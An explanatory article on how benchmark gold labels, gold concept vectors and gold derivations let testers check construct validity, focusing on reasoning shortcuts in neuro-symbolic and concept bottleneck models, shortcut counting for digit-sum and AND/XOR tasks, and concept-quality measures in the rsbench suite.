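# Gold Concepts and Derivations in Benchmarks: Checking the Property a Benchmark Claims to Measure

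## What a benchmark's labels check and what they leave unchecked

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Machine-learning researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to support claims about what a model can do. A benchmark usually stores one correct answer per item. Some also store the facts about the input that the answer depends on, the formula that links those facts to the answer, or a step-by-step derivation of the answer. An outsider can use this extra material to check claims such as "the model has learned the right concepts" or "the model reasons validly", which a count of correct answers may not be enough to verify.

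Suppose a benchmark item shows two images of handwritten digits, a 3 and a 4, and asks for their sum. The sum, 7, is the *task label*, the final answer that the item asks for. The *property under test* is what the benchmark's authors say it measures, which may be more than getting the task label right. In this example, it is reading the digits. A model that mistook the images for a 2 and a 5 would also answer 7, so detecting the mistake requires another *gold label*, a reference value that the benchmark supplies as correct. The sum is one gold label, but the one needed here is the pair (3, 4). This pair is the *gold concept vector*, the list of true concept values for one item, with each digit counting as a concept. The *gold rule* is the formula or program that the benchmark's author used to generate the task labels, in this case addition.

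A second item, in words, reads "Every wren is a bird; every bird has feathers; Pip is a wren. True or false: Pip has feathers?" The task label is "true", and the property under test is whether the model reaches that answer by valid inference from the three premises. The *gold derivation*, a reference chain of steps from premises to conclusion, goes from "Pip is a wren" to "Pip is a bird" to "Pip has feathers". A model could also answer "true" because its training text mentions many feathered wrens, or because most items in the set are true. An *audit* is a check, by someone other than the model's builder, of whether the property under test is present.

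### Construct validity

Psychologists have long tested for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they ask whether each test measures what its designers say it measures. They call this construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), defining it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim that someone makes from the score. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer each problem briefly, and the metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's answer equals the stored one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally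 valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they ask for more clarity where readers stretch the result to "logical reasoning".

In their review, 29 specialists read 445 benchmark papers from six large conferences. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used it for all of it, while 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. The corpus stops at 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Exact match is sufficient for some claims, such as "this model adds handwritten digits correctly", which can be tested by comparing sums.

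Claims about how a model reaches its answer are harder to support, and Bean and colleagues note that for many phenomena the process matters as much as the answer. For the claim that a model "learns concepts", exact match on the sum catches a misread digit only when the misreading changes the total. For "reasons validly", exact match on true or false catches a bad step only when the step flips the answer, and a model that guesses will be right on half of a balanced set. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls answer accuracy "an underdetermined proxy for reasoning" and proposes two other targets: validity, which is whether the written steps support the conclusion, and faithfulness, which is whether those steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. A gold derivation helps check validity but not faithfulness, because a model could write a flawless derivation after reaching its answer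 by other means.

Test theorists call it construct underrepresentation when a test misses relevant parts of what its designers want to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) counts this among the central threats in current LLM research. One remedy is what test theorists call response-process evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes this as evidence about whether the mechanism behind the answers is the one theory predicts. Gold concept vectors can supply some of this evidence.

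How much evidence of validity the labels supply depends on what one takes a construct to be. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for LLMs, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. He prefers the older account of Cronbach and Meehl, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations. A score for reasoning should then rise and fall with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, as the theory predicts. A digit is a simpler construct than reasoning. If a model's reading of each digit appears at a known place in the model, and the model computes the sum from that place alone, then Borsboom's conditions seem quite testable. Freiesleben's objection still applies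 to reasoning. Matching the gold derivations of one logic suite is evidence of valid steps on that suite, but a claim about reasoning in general also needs evidence from the wider network of relations.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) estimates capabilities statistically from scores on many benchmarks at once. Pooling scores should help with faults that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as wrongly labelled items, but it can do little about a fault that all the benchmarks share. For example, if every benchmark in the pool scores only final answers, the pooled estimate is still based only on final answers.

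### Two-stage models

Comparing a model's concepts with gold ones requires a model that predicts concepts explicitly, as a two-stage model does. The first stage maps the input *x* to predicted concept values *c*, and the second maps *c* to the label *y*. The gold concept vector is *c\**. For the digits, *x* is the pair of images, *c* might be (3, 4) or (2, 5), and *y* is 7 either way.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey systems in which the designer supplies the knowledge for the second stage as an explicit rule, K. For the digits, K says that *y* = *c*₁ + *c*₂. Researchers call these systems neuro-symbolic, because a neural network handles perception and symbolic logic handles the inference. The network seldom commits itself to one reading. It spreads probability over the possible pairs, and a probabilistic system of this type gives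 each label the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid c; K)$ is 1 if the pair *c* adds up to *y* and 0 otherwise. Training on task labels pushes up the probability of 7 for this item. Probability on (2, 5) raises the total exactly as much as probability on (3, 4), so the item by itself gives the network no reason to prefer the true pair. Other training items may give it one, depending on the rule and on which pairs the training set contains.

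A *concept bottleneck model* also predicts named concepts first and then the task label from them, but it learns the second stage from data. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction in *Measuring What Matters* (not the similarly titled review by Bean and colleagues). Each of *m* yes-or-no concepts has a detector that maps the input to the probability that the concept is present. A front-end model maps the concept values to a probability for the label, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision. In their melanoma example, the concepts include dots and streaks on the skin. A clinician who distrusts the decision can check the image for streaks.

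An ordinary end-to-end network maps *x* to *y* without an explicit *c*. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) include such networks in rsbench, the suite they present in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They have to extract the concepts from the networks' internal activations, and they warn that this can add noise.

### Labels for training and labels for evaluation

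A benchmark can include gold labels without showing them to the model. A developer may train the network on the pair (3, 4), correcting it whenever it reads something else, or train it on the sum alone and leave the pair for a tester to use afterwards. Only the second arrangement tests whether right sums were enough to produce right readings.

A correct sum is sometimes a reliable guide to the digits. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports an experiment in which one small network read both digits and was trained without digit labels. The test set held 2,000 new items, 20 for each of the 100 possible digit pairs. Ten training runs produced 20,000 readings, of which 19,353 (96.77%) gave the true pair. The other 647 also got the sum wrong, so every reading with a correct sum had the correct digits.

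Theory predicts this. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) states that standard digit addition, whose data contain every combination of digits, provably has no wrong readings that still fit the sums. Bortolotti and colleagues note that this requires the model to process the two images separately, since otherwise it can swap them.

The same type of model fails to identify the digits when it is trained on different data. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the neuro-symbolic system that the ten-run experiment used as the basis for its own, on a variant that restricts the pairs to all-even or all-odd digits. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. The F1 was 0.94 for sums and 0.06 for digits. A reader who saw only the results for sums, 97% correct in the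 ten-run experiment and an F1 of 0.94 in this one, would not have known that the second model failed on the digits.

Marconato and colleagues say that wrong concepts are no problem when the only goal is labels that are accurate and follow the rules. The misreading becomes a problem when somebody reuses the digit reader for another task or takes the predicted concepts as an explanation of the output.

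Benchmarks also differ in which gold labels they withhold from the models. In Bortolotti and colleagues' suite, the neuro-symbolic models receive the rule in a standard machine-readable format, but the tester withholds the concept values. The concept bottleneck models are an exception, because without any concept labels they would be ordinary networks. On the even-odd task they receive 100 labelled examples, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Skirzyński and colleagues instead train their models on concept labels and withhold the gold rule. Since the tester knows both the rule and the concepts, they can trace a failure to a particular missing concept. Outside synthetic data, concept labels are expensive, because a task with *m* concepts costs *m* times as much to annotate.

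### Gold labels and mechanical checkers

Some properties need no gold answer, because a program can test for them directly. Such a *mechanical checker* applies fixed rules to the model's output. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and a program can check this without a stored solution. Skirzyński and colleagues use Sudoku for one of their benchmarks, but they present the grids as images with handwritten entries, so someone has to identify the digits before a program can check the grid. There is no comparable rule for deciding whether an image shows a 3, and a program that tried to decide would be another digit reader with its own errors. The reference value has to come from whoever wrote or labelled the digit, or from the generator that put it there.

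The steps of a derivation are more like the Sudoku rules. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model that learned synthetic logic problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. The researchers sampled four responses to each of 500 new problems, kept the 1,768 with correct answers, and used a theorem prover to test about 89,000 statements in them. Of these, 94.6% followed from the facts of the problem, compared with 98.2% for a second model trained on gold proofs. This is fair evidence for answer-only training, but a statement can follow from the facts without helping to establish the conclusion. The researchers therefore also checked whether the final answer followed from what the model had already established. It did in 89.4% of the first model's correct responses and 97.7% of the second's. The prover tested only the statements that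 a parser extracted, which were simple claims that an entity has or lacks an attribute and included no hypothetical ones.

Other evidence gives less support for checking only the final answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on one deduction problem. Both reached the correct conclusion, but two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's steps introduced unsupported information and a third contradicted the premises. Newer models may reach correct answers through faulty reasoning less often. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between correct answers and correct reasoning, and reports that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. Even so, performance dropped significantly when models had to justify a verdict on a proof in detail instead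 of guessing it.

Comparing a model's reasoning with a gold derivation can penalize a valid argument that takes a different route, whereas a checker that tests each step would accept it. For example, a model may combine "every wren is a bird" and "every bird has feathers" to conclude that every wren has feathers, and then apply this to Pip. The argument is valid, but the comparison marks a step as missing because the model never states that Pip is a bird. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for higher-order logic, therefore lists several minimal derivations per problem and compares the model's reasoning with up to three of the most similar ones. Even with this allowance, critical-step correctness ranged from 17.72% to 27.41% across five models. *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, uses a judge to decide whether the model's own route needed each gold milestone. Claude Sonnet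 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored differently under matching alone, but the difference disappeared once unneeded milestones were excluded.

The gold derivation records what a solution should contain, which makes it possible to measure how much of an unfinished argument is missing. Checking only the steps that are present doesn't measure this, even if every step passes. In *EngTrace*, the wrong answers of four models still contained 46% to 59% of the gold milestones, compared with at most 17.5% expected by chance. Up to a quarter of those answers reached every milestone before going wrong at the end.

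## How wrong concepts can give right answers

A network that reads a 3 and a 4 as a 2 and a 5 still gets the right sum. If its misreadings give the right answer on every training item, the network has learned a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields the right task labels under the given rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed when such shortcuts can arise and derived a way to count them that later work has adopted.

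For the formal definition, let β(*c*) be the label that the rule assigns to the concept vector *c*, and suppose that the network always makes the same prediction for images with the same true concepts. Its behaviour is then a map α from true concept vectors to predicted ones. The intended map leaves every vector unchanged. A reasoning shortcut is a map that changes at least one vector and still satisfies

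$$\beta(\alpha(c^*)) = \beta(c^*) \quad \text{for every } c^* \text{ in the training data.}$$

The equation covers only the combinations of concepts that occur in training, so a network also has a shortcut if it identifies the concepts correctly in all of those combinations but misidentifies them in a combination absent from training.

### Digit sums

Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training items, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a network that reads each image separately. The network gets both sums right if it reads every digit correctly, but also if it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 different readings of these four digits fit the data, and only one of them is correct. Adding two more items rules out the other 59. Given 5 + 5 = 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and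 therefore 4 as 4 in the first sum. Given 5 + 3 = 8, it also has to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

The item 5 + 5 is informative because both images show the same digit. If the training data contain such a pair for every digit, and the network reads both images in the same way, then twice its reading of each digit must equal twice the true digit. All ten readings must therefore be correct, so standard digit addition has no shortcuts for a network of this type. Marconato and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with the general condition for *k* concepts, which is that *k* copies of one value must never give the same label as *k* copies of another.

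XOR on two bits, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, fails this condition. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label, so a network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still get every label right. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is weaker for a model that makes a few label errors, because the bound on the concept error shrinks only as the *k*-th root of the label error. For two digits (*k* = 2), a label error of 1% gives a bound proportional to 10%.

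If the network reads both images together and swaps their digits, no amount of addition data will correct it, because the order of the digits does not affect the sum. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries in the constraints. In its example with four digits, a network that reads each 1 as a 2 and each 2 as a 1 still satisfies every required sum.

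Some rules are symmetric, so a model can swap two concepts and still give the right answer on any amount of data. For example, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that mistakes each for the other will stop whenever it should, even on a test set with every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe what could happen if somebody reused this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. It would mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on. At the other extreme, the rule *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ gives each pair of bits its own label, so a model that gets all four labels right must also have the right bits.

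### Counting the maps for three bits

Bortolotti and colleagues counted the maps from true bits to predicted bits that fit two rules on three bits. AND gives the label 1 only if all three bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of them are. If each predicted bit is paired with a different true bit, there are 3! = 6 possible pairings. Each predicted bit can then copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0, or always be 1. With four options per bit, there are 3! × 4³ = 384 candidate maps.

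With all eight inputs in the training data, AND rules out most of these. A bit that is flipped or always 0 gives the wrong label for (1, 1, 1). A bit that is always 1 gives the wrong label when its true bit is the only 0. So every bit must be a copy, which leaves only the 6 reorderings. XOR also rules out the constant functions, because changing any one true bit has to change the label. But it allows an even number of flips, because two flips cancel out. There are four ways to flip none or two of three bits, so XOR leaves 6 × 4 = 24 maps.

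A single training item excludes far fewer maps. For any given true bit, two of the four functions output 1 and two output 0. If the item's AND label is 1, all three predicted bits must be 1, which leaves 6 × 2³ = 48 maps. If the label is 0, at least one predicted bit must be 0, and the other 336 maps fit. For XOR, half of all maps give the right parity, whichever label the item has.

| Training data | Maps that fit AND | Maps that fit XOR |
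|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | 6 | 24 |
| One item with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One item with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

These counts match those in the rsbench paper. The total of 384 isn't stated in its appendix, but it follows from the constraints listed there, including an optional one that pairs each predicted concept with exactly one true concept. Bortolotti and colleagues call every map in these counts a shortcut, including the intended one. Strictly, the intended map isn't a shortcut, so AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23 when the data are complete. They account for this in the appendix by treating a task as affected only if its count is above 1.

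A count of shortcuts also depends on which maps the network can learn, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of network is assumed. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the 6 and the 24 that XOR is the more ambiguous rule. If the network can instead send each of the eight concept vectors to any vector with the same label, AND is more ambiguous. AND has seven vectors with the label 0 and one with the label 1, so 7⁷ × 1 = 823,543 maps fit. XOR has four of each, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 fit.

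### Counting with a logic solver

Listing the candidate maps soon becomes impossible. With no restrictions, there are 8⁸ (about 17 million) maps for three bits and 16¹⁶ (about 18 billion billion) for four. The countrss algorithm in rsbench instead restates the problem as *model counting*, which means counting the solutions of a logical formula. Specialised solvers for this already exist.

The formula describes a map with two tables of yes-or-no variables. One table has an entry for each pair of a true and a predicted concept, and an entry is "yes" if the predicted concept depends on the true one. The other table does the same for values, so it might have a "yes" where the true value "red" becomes the predicted value "square". The formula then requires that

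- the two tables agree with each other;
- each true value goes to exactly one predicted value, though several true values may share one;
- for every concept vector in the training data, the rule gives the predicted vector the correct label.

Each way of filling in the tables that meets these requirements is one map that fits the data, so the number of solutions is the number of such maps. For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate solver, whose estimate is close to the true count with high probability. A tester can add requirements to represent a particular network design. The tester doesn't have to train a model, but does need the rule and the combinations of concepts in the training data, which a benchmark with gold rules and gold concept vectors provides.

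The method assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that the rule is deterministic, so each concept vector has exactly one label. The first assumption fails if, for example, a van hides a pedestrian from the camera. Bortolotti and colleagues state that all rsbench tasks meet these assumptions except BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images.

The count covers only networks that commit to one reading, but a probabilistic network can divide its confidence between several. Marconato and colleagues explain that in systems such as DeepProbLog, every shortcut that divides confidence is a mixture of maps that fit the data, so no such shortcut exists if only the intended map fits. Other systems also need a condition called extremality, which requires that the best label always be less likely when probability is spread over concept vectors with different labels than it would be if the network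 committed to one vector.

A high count shows that the labels don't penalize shortcuts, though training may still avoid them. If the question is just whether any shortcut exists, the procedure in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* directly checks whether the constraints allow only the intended map.

### What lowers the count

More varied training data help because each new combination of concepts adds an equation that the map must satisfy. In the XOR example, this reduces the number of maps that fit the training data from 192 to 24. More data cannot reduce it further, because the remaining 24 maps already give the right label for every possible input.

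Additional tasks that use the same concepts can remove some of the remaining maps. Marconato and colleagues return to the items 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and add a second label for whether the first digit is greater than the second. This excludes the earlier misreading of 3 and 2 as 1 and 4, but a network can still read them as 4 and 1. If the product is the second label instead, as they then suggest, a network can still get both the sums and the products right by swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, so their claim that only the correct reading survives is not quite right. Using all three labels leaves only the correct reading, because the sum and product fix which two digits are present and the comparison fixes their order.

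Processing objects separately limits what the network can confuse. If each of the three bits has its own reader and the readers cannot exchange places, the AND count drops from 6 to 1 and the XOR count from 24 to 4. If all three bits also share one reader, the XOR count drops to 1, because the reader must flip either every bit or none, and three flips change the label. With two bits, the flips cancel, so a shared reader can still swap 0 and 1. Processing objects separately also requires a program that can separate them. Two digits side by side are easy to separate, but a street scene needs a detector to find each object first, and the detector makes mistakes.

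A designer can also change the rule. If the designer adds to the driving rule that red and green lights never appear together, a network can no longer mistake a pedestrian for a red light in a scene with a green light. Digit addition can't be constrained this way without becoming a different operation. The designer can also make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, which makes it less likely to read two different digits as the same one. Reconstruction doesn't make the network less likely to swap concept names consistently, because such a swap loses no information.

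Bortolotti and colleagues regard concept supervision, which means training the network on gold concept values, as the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts. All the other remedies depend on the task. A second task may have symmetries of its own, and complete data do not help when the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Concept labels work for any rule because they train the network to predict the concepts themselves correctly.

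In the worst case, however, the guarantee requires labels for every combination of concepts, according to Marconato and colleagues, because a flexible enough network can fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow up to 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations, but only 16,082 training images. In their overview of the evidence, concept supervision prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and logic tasks but not on BDD-OIA. Separate processing, where possible, reduces the number of labels needed, because a network that has learned to recognise a 3 can do so in every pair that contains one.

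### When the model also learns the rule

So far the designer has supplied the rule. A concept bottleneck model learns the rule from data, so it can learn the wrong rule as well as the wrong concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case.

If a model learns both its concepts and its rule without concept labels, the concepts have no names until someone assigns them. Swapping 0 and 1 in the concepts is then harmless, provided the rule swaps them too. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and a one-to-one renaming of values, and its rule undoes these changes before applying the true rule. A model that gets the training labels right without meeting this standard has a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

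In their main example, the task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can solve all of these by reducing each digit to 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, which never occurs in training, this gives −1 instead of 1. The model's concepts and rule are both wrong, and both are simpler than the true ones.

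The number of joint shortcuts is the number of (concept map, rule) pairs that fit the data, minus those with the intended semantics. There can be far more candidates than before. For two digits and a yes-or-no label, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, one for each way of labelling the 100 digit pairs. If the count is zero and the model satisfies extremality, a model that fits the label distribution perfectly must have the intended semantics, so task labels can be enough to determine the concepts and the rule together.

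Digit addition meets the requirement, and the experiments agree with the theory. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels reached an F1 of 0.98 for sums, 0.99 for digits and 1.00 for the learned rule. The researchers matched its concepts to the true digits before scoring, so using different names for the digits did not lower its score. On the odd-or-even task with ordinary data, the same type of model scored 0.90 for labels, 0.09 for digits and 0.54 for the rule. Two other systems that learn their own rules had a *concept collapse* (the share of concept values that a model never predicts) of 0.80 on this task. That corresponds to using two of the ten digits, as expected of a model that learned only odd and even.

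Supervising the concepts is no longer enough, because it doesn't constrain the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the restricted pairs from their example and tested it on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Without extra labels, its F1 for the task label was 0.99 on familiar pairs but 0.01 on the new ones. Training the rule on true digits and their labels, without supervising the digit reader, made no difference. Full concept labels alone raised the score to 0.40, and both kinds of supervision together raised it to 0.97. Even with both, the rule averaged only 0.69 when given the true digits, and its score varied widely between runs.

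Less demanding remedies helped less on the ordinary odd-or-even task. Reconstructing the images and encouraging the model to use all its concept values did not help. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, reduced collapse. The model used more of the ten digits, but neither its digit readings nor its rule became more accurate.

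## Comparing a model's concepts with planted ones

A tester needs the true concepts of every test item to tell whether a trained model has learned a shortcut. The rsbench suite of Bortolotti and colleagues supplies them for eight tasks. Three involve arithmetic on handwritten digits, three are logical puzzles about bits, shapes or 3D objects, and two are about driving. In one task, BDD-OIA, people annotated the dashcam images by hand. For the other seven, a program assembled the images from parts whose contents were already recorded, so nobody had to label the finished images by hand.

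### How the suite plants its concepts

SDD-OIA is a synthetic counterpart to BDD-OIA. It has the same four actions (forward, stop, left and right) and the same 21 yes-or-no concepts, but its images are computer-drawn crossroads. Its generator works backwards from the answer:

1. It draws a label, which states the actions that are safe. All labels are equally likely.
2. It draws a concept vector that gives this label under the traffic rules. For "stop", the vector might include a red light.
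3. It chooses objects that fit the concepts and places them where the car's camera can see them.
4. It renders the scene as an image.

This procedure ensures that the image shows all the concepts and that the concepts determine the label, which are the two conditions for counting shortcuts in advance. It also makes the data somewhat less realistic, because some combinations of actions are more common than others in real traffic.

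The generator stores the label and the concept values with each image. The rule comes in DIMACS CNF, a plain-text format for logic solvers, as a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a list of alternatives. For example, "a pedestrian or a red light means stop" becomes the two clauses "no pedestrian, or stop" and "no red light, or stop".

The generators can also produce an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data or rules that differ in a known way from those used in training. In the digit and shape tasks, for instance, the user can list which combinations of concepts may appear in training, and the generator reserves others for a test set.

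### Measures of concept quality

The basic comparison is a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts examples, with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one. If a model reads every digit correctly, all the counts are on the diagonal. If it reads every 3 as a 2, all the counts in row 3 are in column 2, so the matrix shows which concepts the model confuses. Such counts are also useful outside testing. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) use labelled images to estimate how often each detector of a visual feature, such as a bee's fuzzy body, misses the feature or reports it wrongly. They then use these error rates to weight the detectors when choosing the expert rule that best explains an image.

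Concept F1 reduces the matrix to one number. For each value, precision *P* is the share of the model's predictions of that value that are correct, recall *R* is the share of the value's true occurrences that the model finds, and F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The suite averages F1 over the values, so a rare digit counts as much as a common one. With ten equally common digits, random guessing scores about 0.10. A model's concept scores may also carry extra information about the task label, which is called leakage. Concept F1 can't detect it because it is computed only from the predicted values.

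The confusion matrix also gives the model's concept collapse. If the matrix covers *m* concept values and the model predicts *p* of them at least once, then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

A digit reader that outputs only 0, 1, 2 or 3 has *p* = 4 and *m* = 10, so its collapse is 0.6.

One weakness of the collapse measure is that it counts a value as used even if the model predicts it only once. The ordinary test set of MNAdd-EvenOdd, the variant of digit addition with all-even and all-odd pairs, has 960 pairs, or 1,920 digit images. If the four-digit reader predicted each of the six missing digits once, its collapse would fall from 0.6 to 0, even though 1,914 of its 1,920 answers were still 0, 1, 2 or 3. A tester can avoid this by ignoring values that make up less than a minimum share of the predictions.

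Low collapse also doesn't mean that the concepts are right. A reader that mistakes every digit *d* for 9 − *d* uses all ten digits and gets every one wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog five times on the XOR of four bits, with a separate reader for each bit. Its label F1 was 0.99 and its collapse 0.01, but its concept accuracy was 0.51. Flipping none, two or four of the bits leaves their XOR unchanged. Averaged over the eight ways of doing this, half the bits are right, so such flips would produce this accuracy.

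In another experiment, on pairs of equations with handwritten digits, DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.01, a concept accuracy of 0.11 and a concept F1 of 0.03. Random guessing would put both accuracy and F1 near 0.10. If all digits were equally common, a model that gave every image the same digit would have an accuracy of 0.10 and an F1 of about 0.02. The reported scores are closer to the second pattern, so the model probably gave most images the same few digits and used the others only often enough for the collapse to be almost zero.

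Collapse values from different tasks aren't comparable. For SDD-OIA, the suite treats each combination of the 21 concepts as one value, and *m* is the number of combinations that occur in the test set or in the predictions. A model with a collapse of 0.86 on this task may recognise most of the concepts and still produce few distinct combinations, so the figure isn't the share of concepts that the model ignores.

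Bortolotti and colleagues use TCAV to extract concepts from an ordinary network. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for images with a concept from those for images without it. The classifier's weights define a *concept direction* in the activations, which is taken to represent the concept. The suite counts the concept as present if a small step in this direction would raise the network's output.

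The noise in this method has several sources. A network may represent a concept in a form that no linear classifier can separate. It may also detect a pedestrian without relying on the pedestrian for a particular output, in which case TCAV would score the pedestrian as absent. Results also depend on the layer. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the same networks had an average collapse of 0.00 at the first layer and 0.29 at the last. Bortolotti and colleagues say in their main text that the noise contributes to low collapse values, but they warn in their appendix that it can make collapse look too high.

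### Matching concepts that have different names

When a model learns concepts without labels, the tester has to work out which is which before scoring them. Suppose a model sorts 300 shapes into three groups:

| True shape | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| Square | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Triangle | 5 | 5 | 90 |

If the tester assumes that A, B and C mean circle, square and triangle, only 97 shapes (32%) are correct, but if A means square and B means circle, 274 (91%) are. Three groups allow only six pairings, so the tester can try them all. Ten digits allow about 3.6 million, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without listing them. In their 2025 paper on models that learn their own rules, Bortolotti and colleagues note that this method recovers the names exactly when each learned concept corresponds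 to a single true one. When learned concepts mix several true ones, this can be arbitrarily difficult.

Collapse still limits a model's accuracy after matching. If ten digits are equally common and a model uses only *p* of them, a one-to-one pairing can match at most *p* of the ten, so accuracy after matching can't exceed 1 minus the model's collapse. On a small test set, matching can overstate accuracy because the tester picks the pairing that happens to score best. Choosing the pairing on one set of items and scoring it on another avoids this.

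Whether matching is fair depends on where the rule comes from. If the model learned the rule along with the concepts, a consistent swap is harmless. If the designer supplied the rule, the concept names already have fixed meanings, and a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would get a perfect score after matching even though it would be unsafe in an ambulance.

Matching also helps classify failures. In Sudoku, the rules don't change if every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 1. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* proposes that an evaluation treat two shortcuts as one failure if they differ only by such a symmetry. A tester who reports scores before and after matching can tell a model that confuses digits from one that distinguishes them perfectly but misnames them.

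### What the comparisons found

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues tested five types of model, training each type ten times on each task. Two were neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN). LTN treats truth as a matter of degree and trains the network to satisfy the rule as fully as possible. The third type was the concept bottleneck model, which was given concept labels for 20 examples on the shape task Kand-Logic, covering red, squares and circles. The other two were an ordinary network and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model that others had trained to match images with captions.

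Each Kand-Logic item has three images, each with three coloured shapes. The label indicates whether all three images fit the same pattern, for example that exactly two of the shapes have the same colour.

| Model | EvenOdd: label F1 | EvenOdd: concept F1 | EvenOdd: collapse | Kand-Logic: label F1 | Kand-Logic: concept F1 | Kand-Logic: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
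| LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog's result on MNAdd-EvenOdd is the clearest case of a shortcut. Its collapse of 0.61 means it used about four of the ten digits on average, and its concept F1 is lower than random guessing would give. A model that guessed digits at random could not have reached 0.94 on the sums, so DeepProbLog must have misread the digits systematically, in a way that fit the training pairs.

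The results for Kand-Logic are harder to interpret. Its rule depends only on whether colours or shapes are the same, so a network can swap red and blue throughout and still get every label right. The suite's concept F1 counts every such swap as an error. Swaps may account for part of LTN's low score, since LTN's collapse was zero, but DeepProbLog's collapse of 0.69 shows that it also merged concepts.

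CLIP's concept F1 of 0.32 is about what random guessing among three shapes and three colours would give. But its label F1 was 0.99, and a classifier could hardly compare shapes and colours that reliably if CLIP's activations held almost no information about them. TCAV probably missed much of that information. The comparison between models is also uneven, because CLIP and the ordinary network received whole images, while the other three received the shapes already cut out.

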